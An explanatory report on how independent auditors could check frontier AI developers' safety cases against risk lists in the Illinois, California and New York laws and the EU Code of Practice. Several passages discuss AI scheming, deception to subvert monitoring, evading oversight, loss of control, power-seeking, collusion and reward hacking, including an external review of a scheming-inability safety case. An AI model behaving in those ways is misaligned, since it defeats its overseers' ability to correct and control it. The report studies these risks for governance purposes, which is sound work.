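# Third-party audit of frontier AI safety cases against legally required lists of risks

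## Safety cases, audits and lists of risks

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context of use. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil installations write safety cases, often because a regulator must approve one before granting a licence. In the last few years, the idea has spread to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. Over the same period, lawmakers have begun to list risks that developers of these systems must address. A third-party auditor can check a developer's safety case against such a list and report whether the case covers every risk and whether its reasoning about each one is sound. Illinois has passed the first US state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, but none of those audits is due yet.

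Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the move away from the older approach, which was to follow design rules, to a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics argued after those accidents that rules did not push companies to think through the safety of the whole system. A legal list of risks brings back a little of the older approach, because it fixes in advance what the developer must think about. The safety case still leaves the developer free to choose how to argue that each risk is low enough. Combining a fixed list with a free choice of argument causes some of the difficulty in auditing one against the other.

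Buhl and colleagues note that there is little empirical research on how well safety cases work. Practitioners mostly think safety cases are effective, but critics have complained that they create false confidence because a good one is so hard to write and review.

### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketch what each might look like for a current AI model.

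The objectives state what "safe enough" means. In the sketch, the developer must show that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. Few developers could defend a number like that today. According to the paper, early cases will probably rely on vaguer wording, or on stand-ins such as a limit on what the model can do. Either way, an objective has to concern outcomes. "We tested the model with the best available methods" describes a process, and it could be true of a dangerous system.

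The arguments break the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and explain how the evidence supports them. The evidence consists of observable facts, such as test results, reports from outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave, surveys of specialists, or records of how the company makes decisions. The developer bears the burden of proof, so a reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until persuaded otherwise.

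The scope of a safety case states which model the argument covers, with which safeguards, who can use the model, and for how long the argument holds. An auditor's approval applies only under those conditions. The sketch covers a model that people access through a company's servers, and it allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software. Once improvement exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

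Many safety cases set out their reasoning in a notation known as claims, arguments, evidence, or CAE. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about some property, evidence as an artefact that establishes trustworthy facts, and an argument as the rule that gets a reader from one to the other. Here is a small piece of a case in that form, adapted from a template for cyberattack risk by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*:

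- Claim: the model is poor at finding vulnerabilities in software.
- Argument: a model that fails a set of vulnerability-finding exercises will also do poorly at the real task.
- Side-claim: the exercises and the test conditions resemble the real world.
- Evidence: the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on the exercises.

Even with flawless evidence, the claim could be false if the exercises were nothing like real attacks. Writing down the side-claim that the exercises resemble real attacks lets a reviewer challenge it. Specialists call a specific reason to doubt a step like this a defeater.

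(The word "argument" causes some confusion. In CAE it means the single link between a claim and what supports it, whereas Buhl and colleagues use it for the whole hierarchy of claims.)

A side-claim higher up in the same template matters more for lists of risks. The developer splits the claim that a system is safe to deploy into one claim per domain, such as cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. This split works only if the developer has identified every major domain and the individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable total. Goemans and colleagues state both conditions and expect developers to rely on outside parties, including governments, to help support them. A mandated list is one obvious source of support. It can show that the developer did not choose the domains to suit itself, but not that the domains are complete, since that depends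 on how good the list is. It also provides no evidence about whether the total risk is acceptable.

### Four kinds of argument

Most writing on AI safety cases uses the four kinds of argument set out in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024), a paper on how developers could justify deploying advanced AI. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. In a control argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause one given the measures around it, such as monitoring or limits on its internet access. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause a catastrophe but claims that it will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers, once people have good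 reason to think them at least as credible as human decision-makers.

The kind of argument determines what an auditor should look for. An inability argument depends on whether the testers got the best out of the model, since failing a badly run test is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. A control argument depends on whether the people probing the safeguards were as resourceful as real attackers, or as the model itself. A trustworthiness argument must address the possibility that a model behaves well because it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought ruling this out would take fundamental research. A deference argument first requires a trustworthiness argument about the adviser.

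Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the four kinds of argument roughly in that order as their systems grew more capable. Recent company policy fits this fairly well, though developers tend to add new kinds of argument to the earlier ones rather than replace them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls for a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The policy allows this argument to rest heavily at first on what the systems cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument is likely to need some mix of tests of ability (inability), monitoring and internal restrictions (control), and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive (trustworthiness).

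The scheme is widely used. Feakins and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report defines safety cases by reference to the Clymer and Buhl papers, and that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute built their own templates on Clymer's categories. Drawing on safety engineering, they object that AI safety cases mostly address whether a finished model is fit to release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, with flight tests as one step among many. A case that someone writes at the end, around whatever the tests showed, risks becoming what the field calls "paper safety", a document that merely justifies a decision already made. The criticism seems fair to Clymer's paper, which deliberately concentrates on deployment, and less fair to Buhl's, which describes a document that the developer starts during design and keeps updating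 after release. Whichever paper a company follows, if its safety case contains nothing about how it trained the model, the auditor has nothing about training to check.

### Frameworks, reports and auditors

A framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and reducing severe risks across all of its frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. A developer can build a case on its framework, for instance by showing that a model stays below the danger thresholds the framework sets. Buhl and colleagues insist that the case must also defend the framework by explaining why a model below those thresholds poses no unacceptable risk.

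Developers can sign the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories adopt a framework and then, before they put a model on the market, give the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which describes the model and how they assessed and reduced its risks. The report may contain most of what a safety case needs without arranging it as an argument.

Anthropic uses the term "risk report" for a periodic public account of its models' capabilities, the specific ways they might do harm, the protections in place and the overall remaining risk. Such a report can conclude that a risk is real but justified by the benefits, whereas a safety case is an argument that the system meets an objective set beforehand. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomed the added transparency but pointed out that the reports still rely largely on the company's own claims. Anthropic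 aims to have outside parties review them.

An auditor may well find that no single document amounts to a safety case, and have to piece one together from these.

Evaluators also differ from auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation behind it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit can include both. It systematically examines a company's activities, records, technology and claims to assure other people that the company's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. For example, an evaluator might run a set of biology questions on a model and report the score. An auditor asks whether the score supports the company's conclusion, whether the company left out other tests it ran, and whether the tested model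 is the one customers now use. One organisation can do both jobs, but a good score from an evaluator is not an audit. The paper calls judging a whole system or company from an isolated test of one part an "abstraction error".

Writers use these terms differently. Clymer and colleagues use "evaluator" for whoever judges the safety case, such as a regulator, which is close to the opposite of the sense above. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) prefer "review" for checks against a company's voluntary commitments and keep "audit" for more formal checks, typically against legal duties.

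### Three questions an auditor may have to answer

A client, a regulator or a law can ask an auditor for quite different things.

One kind of audit checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues call this a compliance review. The reviewer can list the specific controls in the framework and look for proof that the company carried out each one, using internal records, staff interviews and, in the most thorough version, the company's technical systems.

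An auditor can also check whether the safety case addresses every listed risk. This requires the list and the safety case. In its simplest form, the check needs little technical judgement and no access to the model, so it is easy to carry out, but a developer can also pass it easily by writing a paragraph on each risk.

The hardest question for an auditor is whether the system is safe enough. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which examine whether a framework and the company's implementation of it are enough to deal with the risks. Deciding whether a particular system is safe requires the same kind of judgement as an adequacy review. The auditor has to weigh the argument and the evidence, and somebody must already have decided how much risk is acceptable.

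A developer can follow its own procedure and address every risk listed in law even though its system is not safe enough. Suppose a developer's framework requires three rounds of testing and a safety committee's signature, and the law lists four risks. The developer completes all three rounds, the committee signs, and the published safety case has a chapter on each risk. The chapter on cyberattacks reports that the model failed every hacking exercise, but the testers gave it no tools. Customers will be able to connect it to a code editor and a network scanner, and with those it passes most of the exercises. An auditor who checked only whether the developer followed its procedure and covered the listed risks would not discover this problem.

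In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, outside reviewers Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praised the clarity of the argument and the decision to publish the tests. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that mattered, that it lacked such stealth in real deployment. They also doubted that severe harm requires much stealth. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without anyone hiding anything.

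Barrett and colleagues found that the safety case had not shown the model to be safe, but they did not find the model unsafe. That counts as a failure only because a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. The answer on procedure is not a clear "yes" either, because the reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case in deciding to release the model or had written it purely as research.

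### False passes and false fails

An auditor makes a false pass by accepting something that does not meet the standard, and a false fail by rejecting something that does. Homewood and colleagues mention that inaccurate reviews can create a false sense of security or damage a company's reputation. False fails can also delay useful products and make companies resent the process. A stricter auditor will usually make fewer false passes but more false fails. Buhl and colleagues accept that inadequate safety cases will sometimes pass, because reviewing them takes subjective judgement, whereas the weakness of fixed rules is that they leave loopholes.

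Whether a verdict is false depends on which question the auditor was answering. In the invented example above, an auditor who reports "the document addresses all four risks" has made no error, but a customer or a minister would be wrong to read that sentence as "the system is safe". Brundage and colleagues borrow the term "expectations gap" from financial auditing for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor set out to check.

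False passes on the safety question are also very hard to catch afterwards. The objective in Buhl's sketch is a chance below one in ten million per year of an event with 1,000 or more deaths. A system with ten thousand times that risk, or one in a thousand per year, would still have about a 99% chance of going ten years without such an event if the risk stayed constant. Ten years without one would therefore give the auditor almost no evidence about whether the pass was right.

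## What current laws list and what they require to be checked

Four texts now list risks for frontier developers to address. Illinois, California and New York have passed laws that share one short definition of catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice has a much longer list, but signing the Code is voluntary. Of the four, only the Illinois law requires developers to hire an auditor.

### The risks in the Illinois law

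The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, still often called SB 315, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to the legislation tracker LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026.

Under the Act, a frontier developer is anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework and hire an auditor, so a start-up with little revenue has neither duty, however capable its model is.

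The law's list of risks sits inside its definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

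- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form elsewhere, from lawful federal government activity, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

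An auditor has to read these conditions together, and they exclude more than a quick reading suggests. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to help it attack a hospital network, supervising the model throughout, and more than 50 patients die. The cyberattack part of the definition seems not to cover this attack because people were overseeing the model, though it would cover the same attack by a model acting alone. A model that helped with a million small frauds might cause $2 billion of losses, but a developer could reasonably argue that these were not a single incident. A framework could omit both dangers and still match the legal definition.

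The definition also specifies how severe an incident must be, but not how likely. It gives no number for when a risk becomes "material", and nothing like the one-in-ten-million objective in the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched. The developer sets its own thresholds.

### Ten topics for a framework

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics:

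1. bringing national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. defining and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and how well the mitigations work
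6. revisiting and updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from tampering or theft
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing the company internally so that all this happens
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

Most of these topics are things a company does, whereas the definition of catastrophic risk covers things that could go wrong. An auditor therefore has two lists, one of three kinds of event and one of ten topics, and the Act does not make clear how they relate. Suppose a framework has thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks but none for models that evade control. One auditor might say that the developer has described its approach to thresholds, which is all the second topic requires. Another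 might say that a framework for managing catastrophic risks must address every kind of catastrophic risk in the definition. The second reading seems closer to the law's purpose, but the wording does not settle which is correct.

The only specific model misbehavior that the ten topics name is circumventing oversight during internal use. The Act covers deception in its definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer must describe in its framework how it would identify and respond to such an incident, but does not have to argue in advance that the model will not deceive anyone.

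Section 10 of the Act contains the framework provisions and several other duties. When a large frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, it must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, although the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

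### The Illinois audit

Each year, a large frontier developer must retain an independent third party, under rules on access, pay and competence, to audit its compliance. The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the explanation and rationale for each, and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including how it has designated and empowered senior staff to carry out its duties
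- a list of the people who worked on the audit
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have
- the method of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

The auditor has wide discretion because the Act does not define "substantially complied" or "material deviations". But the list does not require an opinion on whether a model is safe, or on whether the developer's reasons for thinking so are sound.

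Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and an alert by Wilson Sonsini (2026) describe an audit of the framework requirements. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Cooley describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act.

The wording of the enrolled text, the version that both houses passed, strongly suggests that the audit covers all of Section 10 but not the rest of the Act. The audit is of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", and the same phrase appears three more times in the required contents of the report. When the drafters meant the whole law, they wrote "this Act", as they did in the same subsection when listing documents the auditor may see. The audit therefore covers not only the framework but also the transparency reports,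 the summaries on internal use and the ban on misleading statements, which are all in Section 10. The duties to report incidents to the state, file disclosure statements and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit does not cover them.

One provision, however, suggests that someone involved in the drafting thought the Illinois audit covered incident reporting too. It lets developers comply with a federal regime instead of the Illinois law, if the state designates that regime as equivalent. The federal regime must require audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. This is weaker evidence than the words that create the audit, and the practical difference is fairly small. Under the eighth framework topic, an auditor will still look at how the company identifies and responds to incidents, but does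 not have to check that each report reached the state within the legal limit of 72 hours.

(No federal regime of this kind existed when Latham & Watkins wrote in July 2026. A presidential order the month before had set up only a voluntary government review of new frontier models.)

The firms also disagree about what the state receives. Cooley tells clients that the developer must give the state the audit report, and doesn't mention redactions. The other three firms correctly describe a redacted report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. If those officials ask for access to the report, the developer must provide it, again with redactions. The developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security,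 or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of what it removed and its reasons, as far as those same concerns allow.

The Act's audit provisions give officials no right to an unredacted audit report, but the Act exempts from freedom-of-information requests any such report "in the possession of" the agency or the attorney general. Legislators evidently expected the state to hold some unredacted copies, perhaps after an investigation or because a developer volunteered one.

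The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor's first report. The framework duty begins on the same day, so an auditor who started work in January 2028 would find almost no history of compliance with an Illinois framework. The first published reports could easily come in late 2028 or 2029.

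A developer that does not have an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. The same limits apply to a developer that breaks its own framework. The Act has no separate penalty for an unfavorable audit report, but the attorney general can read the published version. Cooley warns that such reports may become "roadmaps for regulators".

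### California and New York

California acted first, enacting SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law has applied since January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policy documents, has the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same ten framework topics as the later Illinois law. The California law does not require audits.

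SB 53 mentions third parties in two places. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using them, and its transparency report must state how far third-party evaluators were involved. Latham & Watkins points out that this requires developers to describe their own policy, not to undergo an audit. On the wording alone, a developer could comply by writing that it seldom uses outside assessors and reporting that none took part.

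Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions determine who falls under the law. The definition of catastrophic risk is not included, so the review will not automatically cover whether the list of risks is out of date.

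New York's governor signed the State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also has the same definition and ten topics, and does not require an audit.

One difference in wording would matter a great deal to an auditor. In California and Illinois, a framework describes how the developer "approaches" each topic, while in New York it describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one.

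For example, one company writes that it protects model weights with security measures in proportion to the risk. Another writes that two named officers must approve every copy of the weights, and that an outside firm tries to break in twice a year. Both have described an approach, but the first has probably not described in detail how it protects the weights.

The wording also affects what an auditor can check, because all three laws require developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a framework promises that two officers will approve each copy, an auditor can check the access log. It is hard to think of a record that would show a company breaking a promise to be proportionate. A developer that only has to describe an approach therefore has a reason to stay vague, since the state could later accuse it of breaking any specific promise, while New York's wording encourages developers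 to be specific.

Illinois has an auditor, but its law is worded more weakly than New York's, which provides for no auditor. Companies that work in both states will probably write one framework to satisfy both, which would give the Illinois auditor specific promises to check. But if the framework were vague, the auditor could not report the vagueness itself as a breach of Illinois law.

Nobody has yet had to decide how much detail New York requires. The New York State Legislature gave a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, including rules for additional reporting or publication, and the office could perhaps use that power to clarify how much detail is enough. Even then, "in detail" is a standard for the description, so a company could meet it by thoroughly describing a poor method.

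### The EU's open search and its four fixed risks

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US states. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties. Companies can use other ways, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's objectives as reproduced online in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

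Measure 2.1 of the chapter has two parts. In one, the company compiles its own list of risks that could come from its model, based on five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples range from major accidents to damage to public mental health, democratic processes and the environment. The company must draw on general research, on what it knows about its own model and similar ones, and on relevant information from the EU's AI Office. It then analyses each risk on the list, decides which are systemic, and can drop the rest. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.

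The other part of the measure removes that option for four specified risks, which every signatory must identify and assess:

- enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do.

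To help with the search, an appendix lists possible sources of systemic risk. Fourteen are capabilities, such as evading human oversight or automating AI research. Ten are propensities, or behavioral tendencies, such as colluding with other AI systems. Another 13, grouped as affordances and other sources, concern the model's configuration and surroundings, such as its access to tools or its number of users.

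It is unclear whether a company must consider all 37 entries. The appendix calls them potential sources and says the list is not exhaustive. But the Code's glossary treats "including" and its variants as introducing a minimum set, and each of the three lists begins with "include", which suggests that a company should consider every entry at least briefly. However, the measure itself calls for analysis of "relevant characteristics" of each risk, "such as" its sources, which could allow a company to skip some. Under either reading, the company uses the entries to find risks, and no measure requires it to make a separate claim about each entry or test for each one.

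The Code's description of loss of control is slightly more detailed, naming eight things from which the risk may emerge, including deception, self-replication, resistance to having its goals changed, and power-seeking. Of the four texts, this comes closest to listing sub-issues, meaning separately checkable problems within a broad risk. Again, the Code requires signatories to assess loss of control as a whole, not to make a finding on each of the eight.

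### What the developer must justify to the AI Office

For each systemic risk it identifies, a signatory develops scenarios, runs tests, models how the harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria from its own framework. For the four specified risks, those criteria must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, at least one of which the model has not reached. The signatory must also leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that failed to reveal everything the model can do.

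The results go into the Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and set out the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how the company decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders influenced the decision.

This comes close to requiring a safety case. The justification is an argument that the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which it would fail play much the same role as a safety case's scope. The main difference is that each company chooses its own objective, the standard of acceptable risk, though it has to justify the choice.

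The AI Office sees much more than Illinois officials will. A signatory must give it access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, redacted only where national security laws require it. The signatory can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith, but it must provide an interim report containing the justification without delay. The signatory must update the report if something later seriously undermines the justification. For its most capable models, it must provide an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

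The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), its enforcement powers include requesting information, getting access to models and recalling them.

### External evaluators in the EU Code

Appendix 3.5 requires a signatory to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own testing. It allows two exemptions.

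A company does not need external evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the company must foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and there must be no known differences that would materially increase the risk. A model that advances the frontier should fail this test because of its higher benchmark scores. However, the reference model need not have gone through the Code's full assessment if it was on the market before the Commission published the Code, the company knows enough about it, and nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

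The other exemption applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators and cannot appoint any. The company must have started its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption is sensible while few organisations can do the work, but a model can reach the market under it with no outside testing. The Model Report must explain how the company met the conditions for whichever exemption it used.

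After a model's release, signatories must still give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

In Brundage and colleagues' terms, all these people are evaluators rather than auditors. The Code does not require them to judge whether the tests support the company's justification.

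### What each regime has an outsider check

| Regime | What the developer must produce | What an independent outsider must check |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | A framework on ten topics, transparency reports, and summaries of internal-use risks | Every year from 2028, whether the developer substantially complied with Section 10, and the state of its internal controls |
| California | Much the same documents | Nothing |
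| New York | Much the same documents, with a framework written "in detail" | Nothing |
| EU Code | A framework, and a Model Report that justifies the remaining risk | How the model performs in tests for each systemic risk, unless an exemption applies |

None of the four laws requires a third party to judge a full safety case against a detailed list of sub-issues, though several provisions come close.

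In Illinois, the ban on misleading statements could lead an auditor to examine the evidence for a company's safety claims. The audit covers the ban because it is in Section 10. If a company announced that its model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon, an auditor who wanted to know whether the announcement was misleading would have to look at the tests behind it, which is part of reviewing a safety case. But the auditor would check only what the company chose to state publicly, and a false statement would not breach the ban if the company had reasonable grounds for it and acted in good faith.

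A developer's own framework can also widen the audit. Anthropic's policy, for instance, calls for a strong argument that its systems will not carry out certain kinds of sabotage. To check compliance with a promise like that, an Illinois auditor might have to judge whether the argument is strong, though a cautious auditor could confirm only that the argument exists and that the right people approved it. The developer could also withdraw the promise, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

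Cooley expects such audits to involve demonstrating that mitigations work. That is more than the Illinois General Assembly requires the report to contain, although an ambitious auditor could try to fit it under the "detailed assessment" of internal controls.

Under the EU Code, someone must assure a company's board, or a similar body, that the company's processes for managing systemic risk are adequate. This assurance must be external only "as appropriate", and the Code does not assume that a company has third-party auditors. The Code also calls for outside security reviews where a company's own expertise is inadequate, but these concern the protection of the model from theft and misuse. Once a model is on the market, signatories must assess at least once a year whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. These assessments match what Homewood and colleagues call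 an adequacy review and a compliance review, except that the company can do both itself.

The only outsider left is the AI Office, which will receive the justification. If its staff tested the reasoning about each risk in a Model Report, they would be doing most of what a safety case reviewer does. The Code lets them request more samples of test results and further documentation. It does not require them to reach a verdict, and a company does not have to wait for one before releasing the model.

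## Why there is no agreed list of AI safety sub-issues

The US state laws and the EU Code list only three or four broad risks, but a legislator who wanted a more detailed list could draw on many published ones. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 74 frameworks and taxonomies of AI risk and, to compare their coverage, sorts 1,725 entries extracted from them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. According to a 2024 preprint of the same work, the average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and individual frameworks cover from one to 20.

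### Five lists compared

The table below compares the two legal lists with three others. Brundage and colleagues propose that audits of frontier developers cover four categories: intentional misuse, unintended system behavior, information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also has four categories. Three are kinds of misuse: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The fourth combines misalignment, where a model has aims its developers did not intend, with the risks of models that can do AI research. The last column shows the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, by Slattery and colleagues.

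| Issue | US state definition | EU Code's four specified risks | Brundage and colleagues | Google DeepMind | Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Not listed | A risk of its own | Large-scale disinformation, under misuse | Under misuse, marked "exploratory" | Split between misuse and dangerous capabilities |
| Accidents without malice | Only if the model evades control, or does unsupervised what would be a serious crime | Partly, under loss of control and CBRN accidents | Unintended system behavior | Misalignment only | Lack of robustness, and AI pursuing its own goals |
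| Theft of model weights | Outside the definition, but a required framework topic | Outside the four, but a separate security duty | Information security | A reason for security measures, not a risk domain | System security vulnerabilities |
| Social harms | Not listed | Outside the four, but within the open search for other risks | Emergent social phenomena, without structural change | Not a domain | Several domains, including socioeconomic harm |
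| Several AI systems interacting | Not listed | Outside the four, though collusion is a listed source of risk | Not named | Not a domain | A subdomain of its own |

Everyone who wrote one of these lists thinks developers should prevent the theft of model weights, but only Brundage and colleagues make information security a main category. Their comparison marks information security as "fully included" in the California and New York laws. That is right for the laws as a whole, since both require a framework to cover the protection of unreleased weights, but the laws' definition of catastrophic risk does not mention weight theft. Two auditors working from the same statute could therefore disagree about whether weight theft is on the list, if one took the list to be the definition and the other took it to be the ten framework topics.

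Slattery and colleagues found risks from interaction between AI systems in only 7% of the frameworks they reviewed. These risks include collusion between different companies' agents and errors that cascade through a chain of agents that rely on each other's work.

### Cause, harm or capability

Much of the disagreement is about how to sort risks. Suppose a gang steals a model's weights, strips out the safeguards and uses the model to talk bank employees into transferring money. This is a security failure if risks are sorted by cause, fraud if they are sorted by harm, and manipulation if they are sorted by what the model can do. All three labels are correct, but a developer might put the scenario under one of them in its safety case, and an auditor who looks under another could report a gap that does not exist.

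Slattery and colleagues dealt with this by building two taxonomies. One sorts risks by their effects into the 24 subdomains. The other sorts them by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intended, and whether it happens before or after deployment. According to the preprint, 42% of the entries are about risks attributed to decisions by AI systems, and 38% are about risks attributed to decisions by people. Most of the rest are ambiguous or involve both. The researchers acknowledge that the scheme is a simplification, because many risks come from interactions between people and AI systems.

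Loss of control is particularly hard to classify. Brundage and colleagues put it under unintended behavior because the developers did not intend it, even if the model is coherently pursuing a goal of its own. They note that some taxonomies give it a separate category and that others treat misalignment as a cause of it. The EU Code lists the outcome, in which humans lose the ability to direct or shut down a model. Google DeepMind sets a threshold for the abilities that would make this outcome possible: enough stealth for a model to get around basic oversight, and enough awareness of its situation to know when to try.

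The choice of scheme also affects which risks get listed. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe that many companies' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and pay less attention to the tools it has and the setting it works in. They also argue that capability thresholds are poorly suited to risks that a model's performance does not reveal, such as harm to fundamental rights. A developer whose list consists of capability thresholds has no obvious place for such a risk, even if its staff take it seriously.

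### Differences in detail

Lists also differ widely in length. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) describe the list used by their audit firm, Eticas. It has 70 active subcategories, while another taxonomy they mention has 314 types of risk, extracted from regulations and company policies. Slattery and colleagues noticed a trade-off. Many taxonomies try to include everything and end up with overlapping categories, while others stay short and leave risks out.

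A longer list of risks is not necessarily more detailed where it matters to a safety case. *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public guide to its repository, has a single subdomain for AI systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes. This subdomain includes reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing what the developers wanted), goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that matched the intended one only during training), deception, power-seeking and self-proliferation. Discrimination and toxic content get three subdomains. The EU Code is far shorter overall, but it names eight possible sources of loss of control, so it gives an auditor more detail on this risk.

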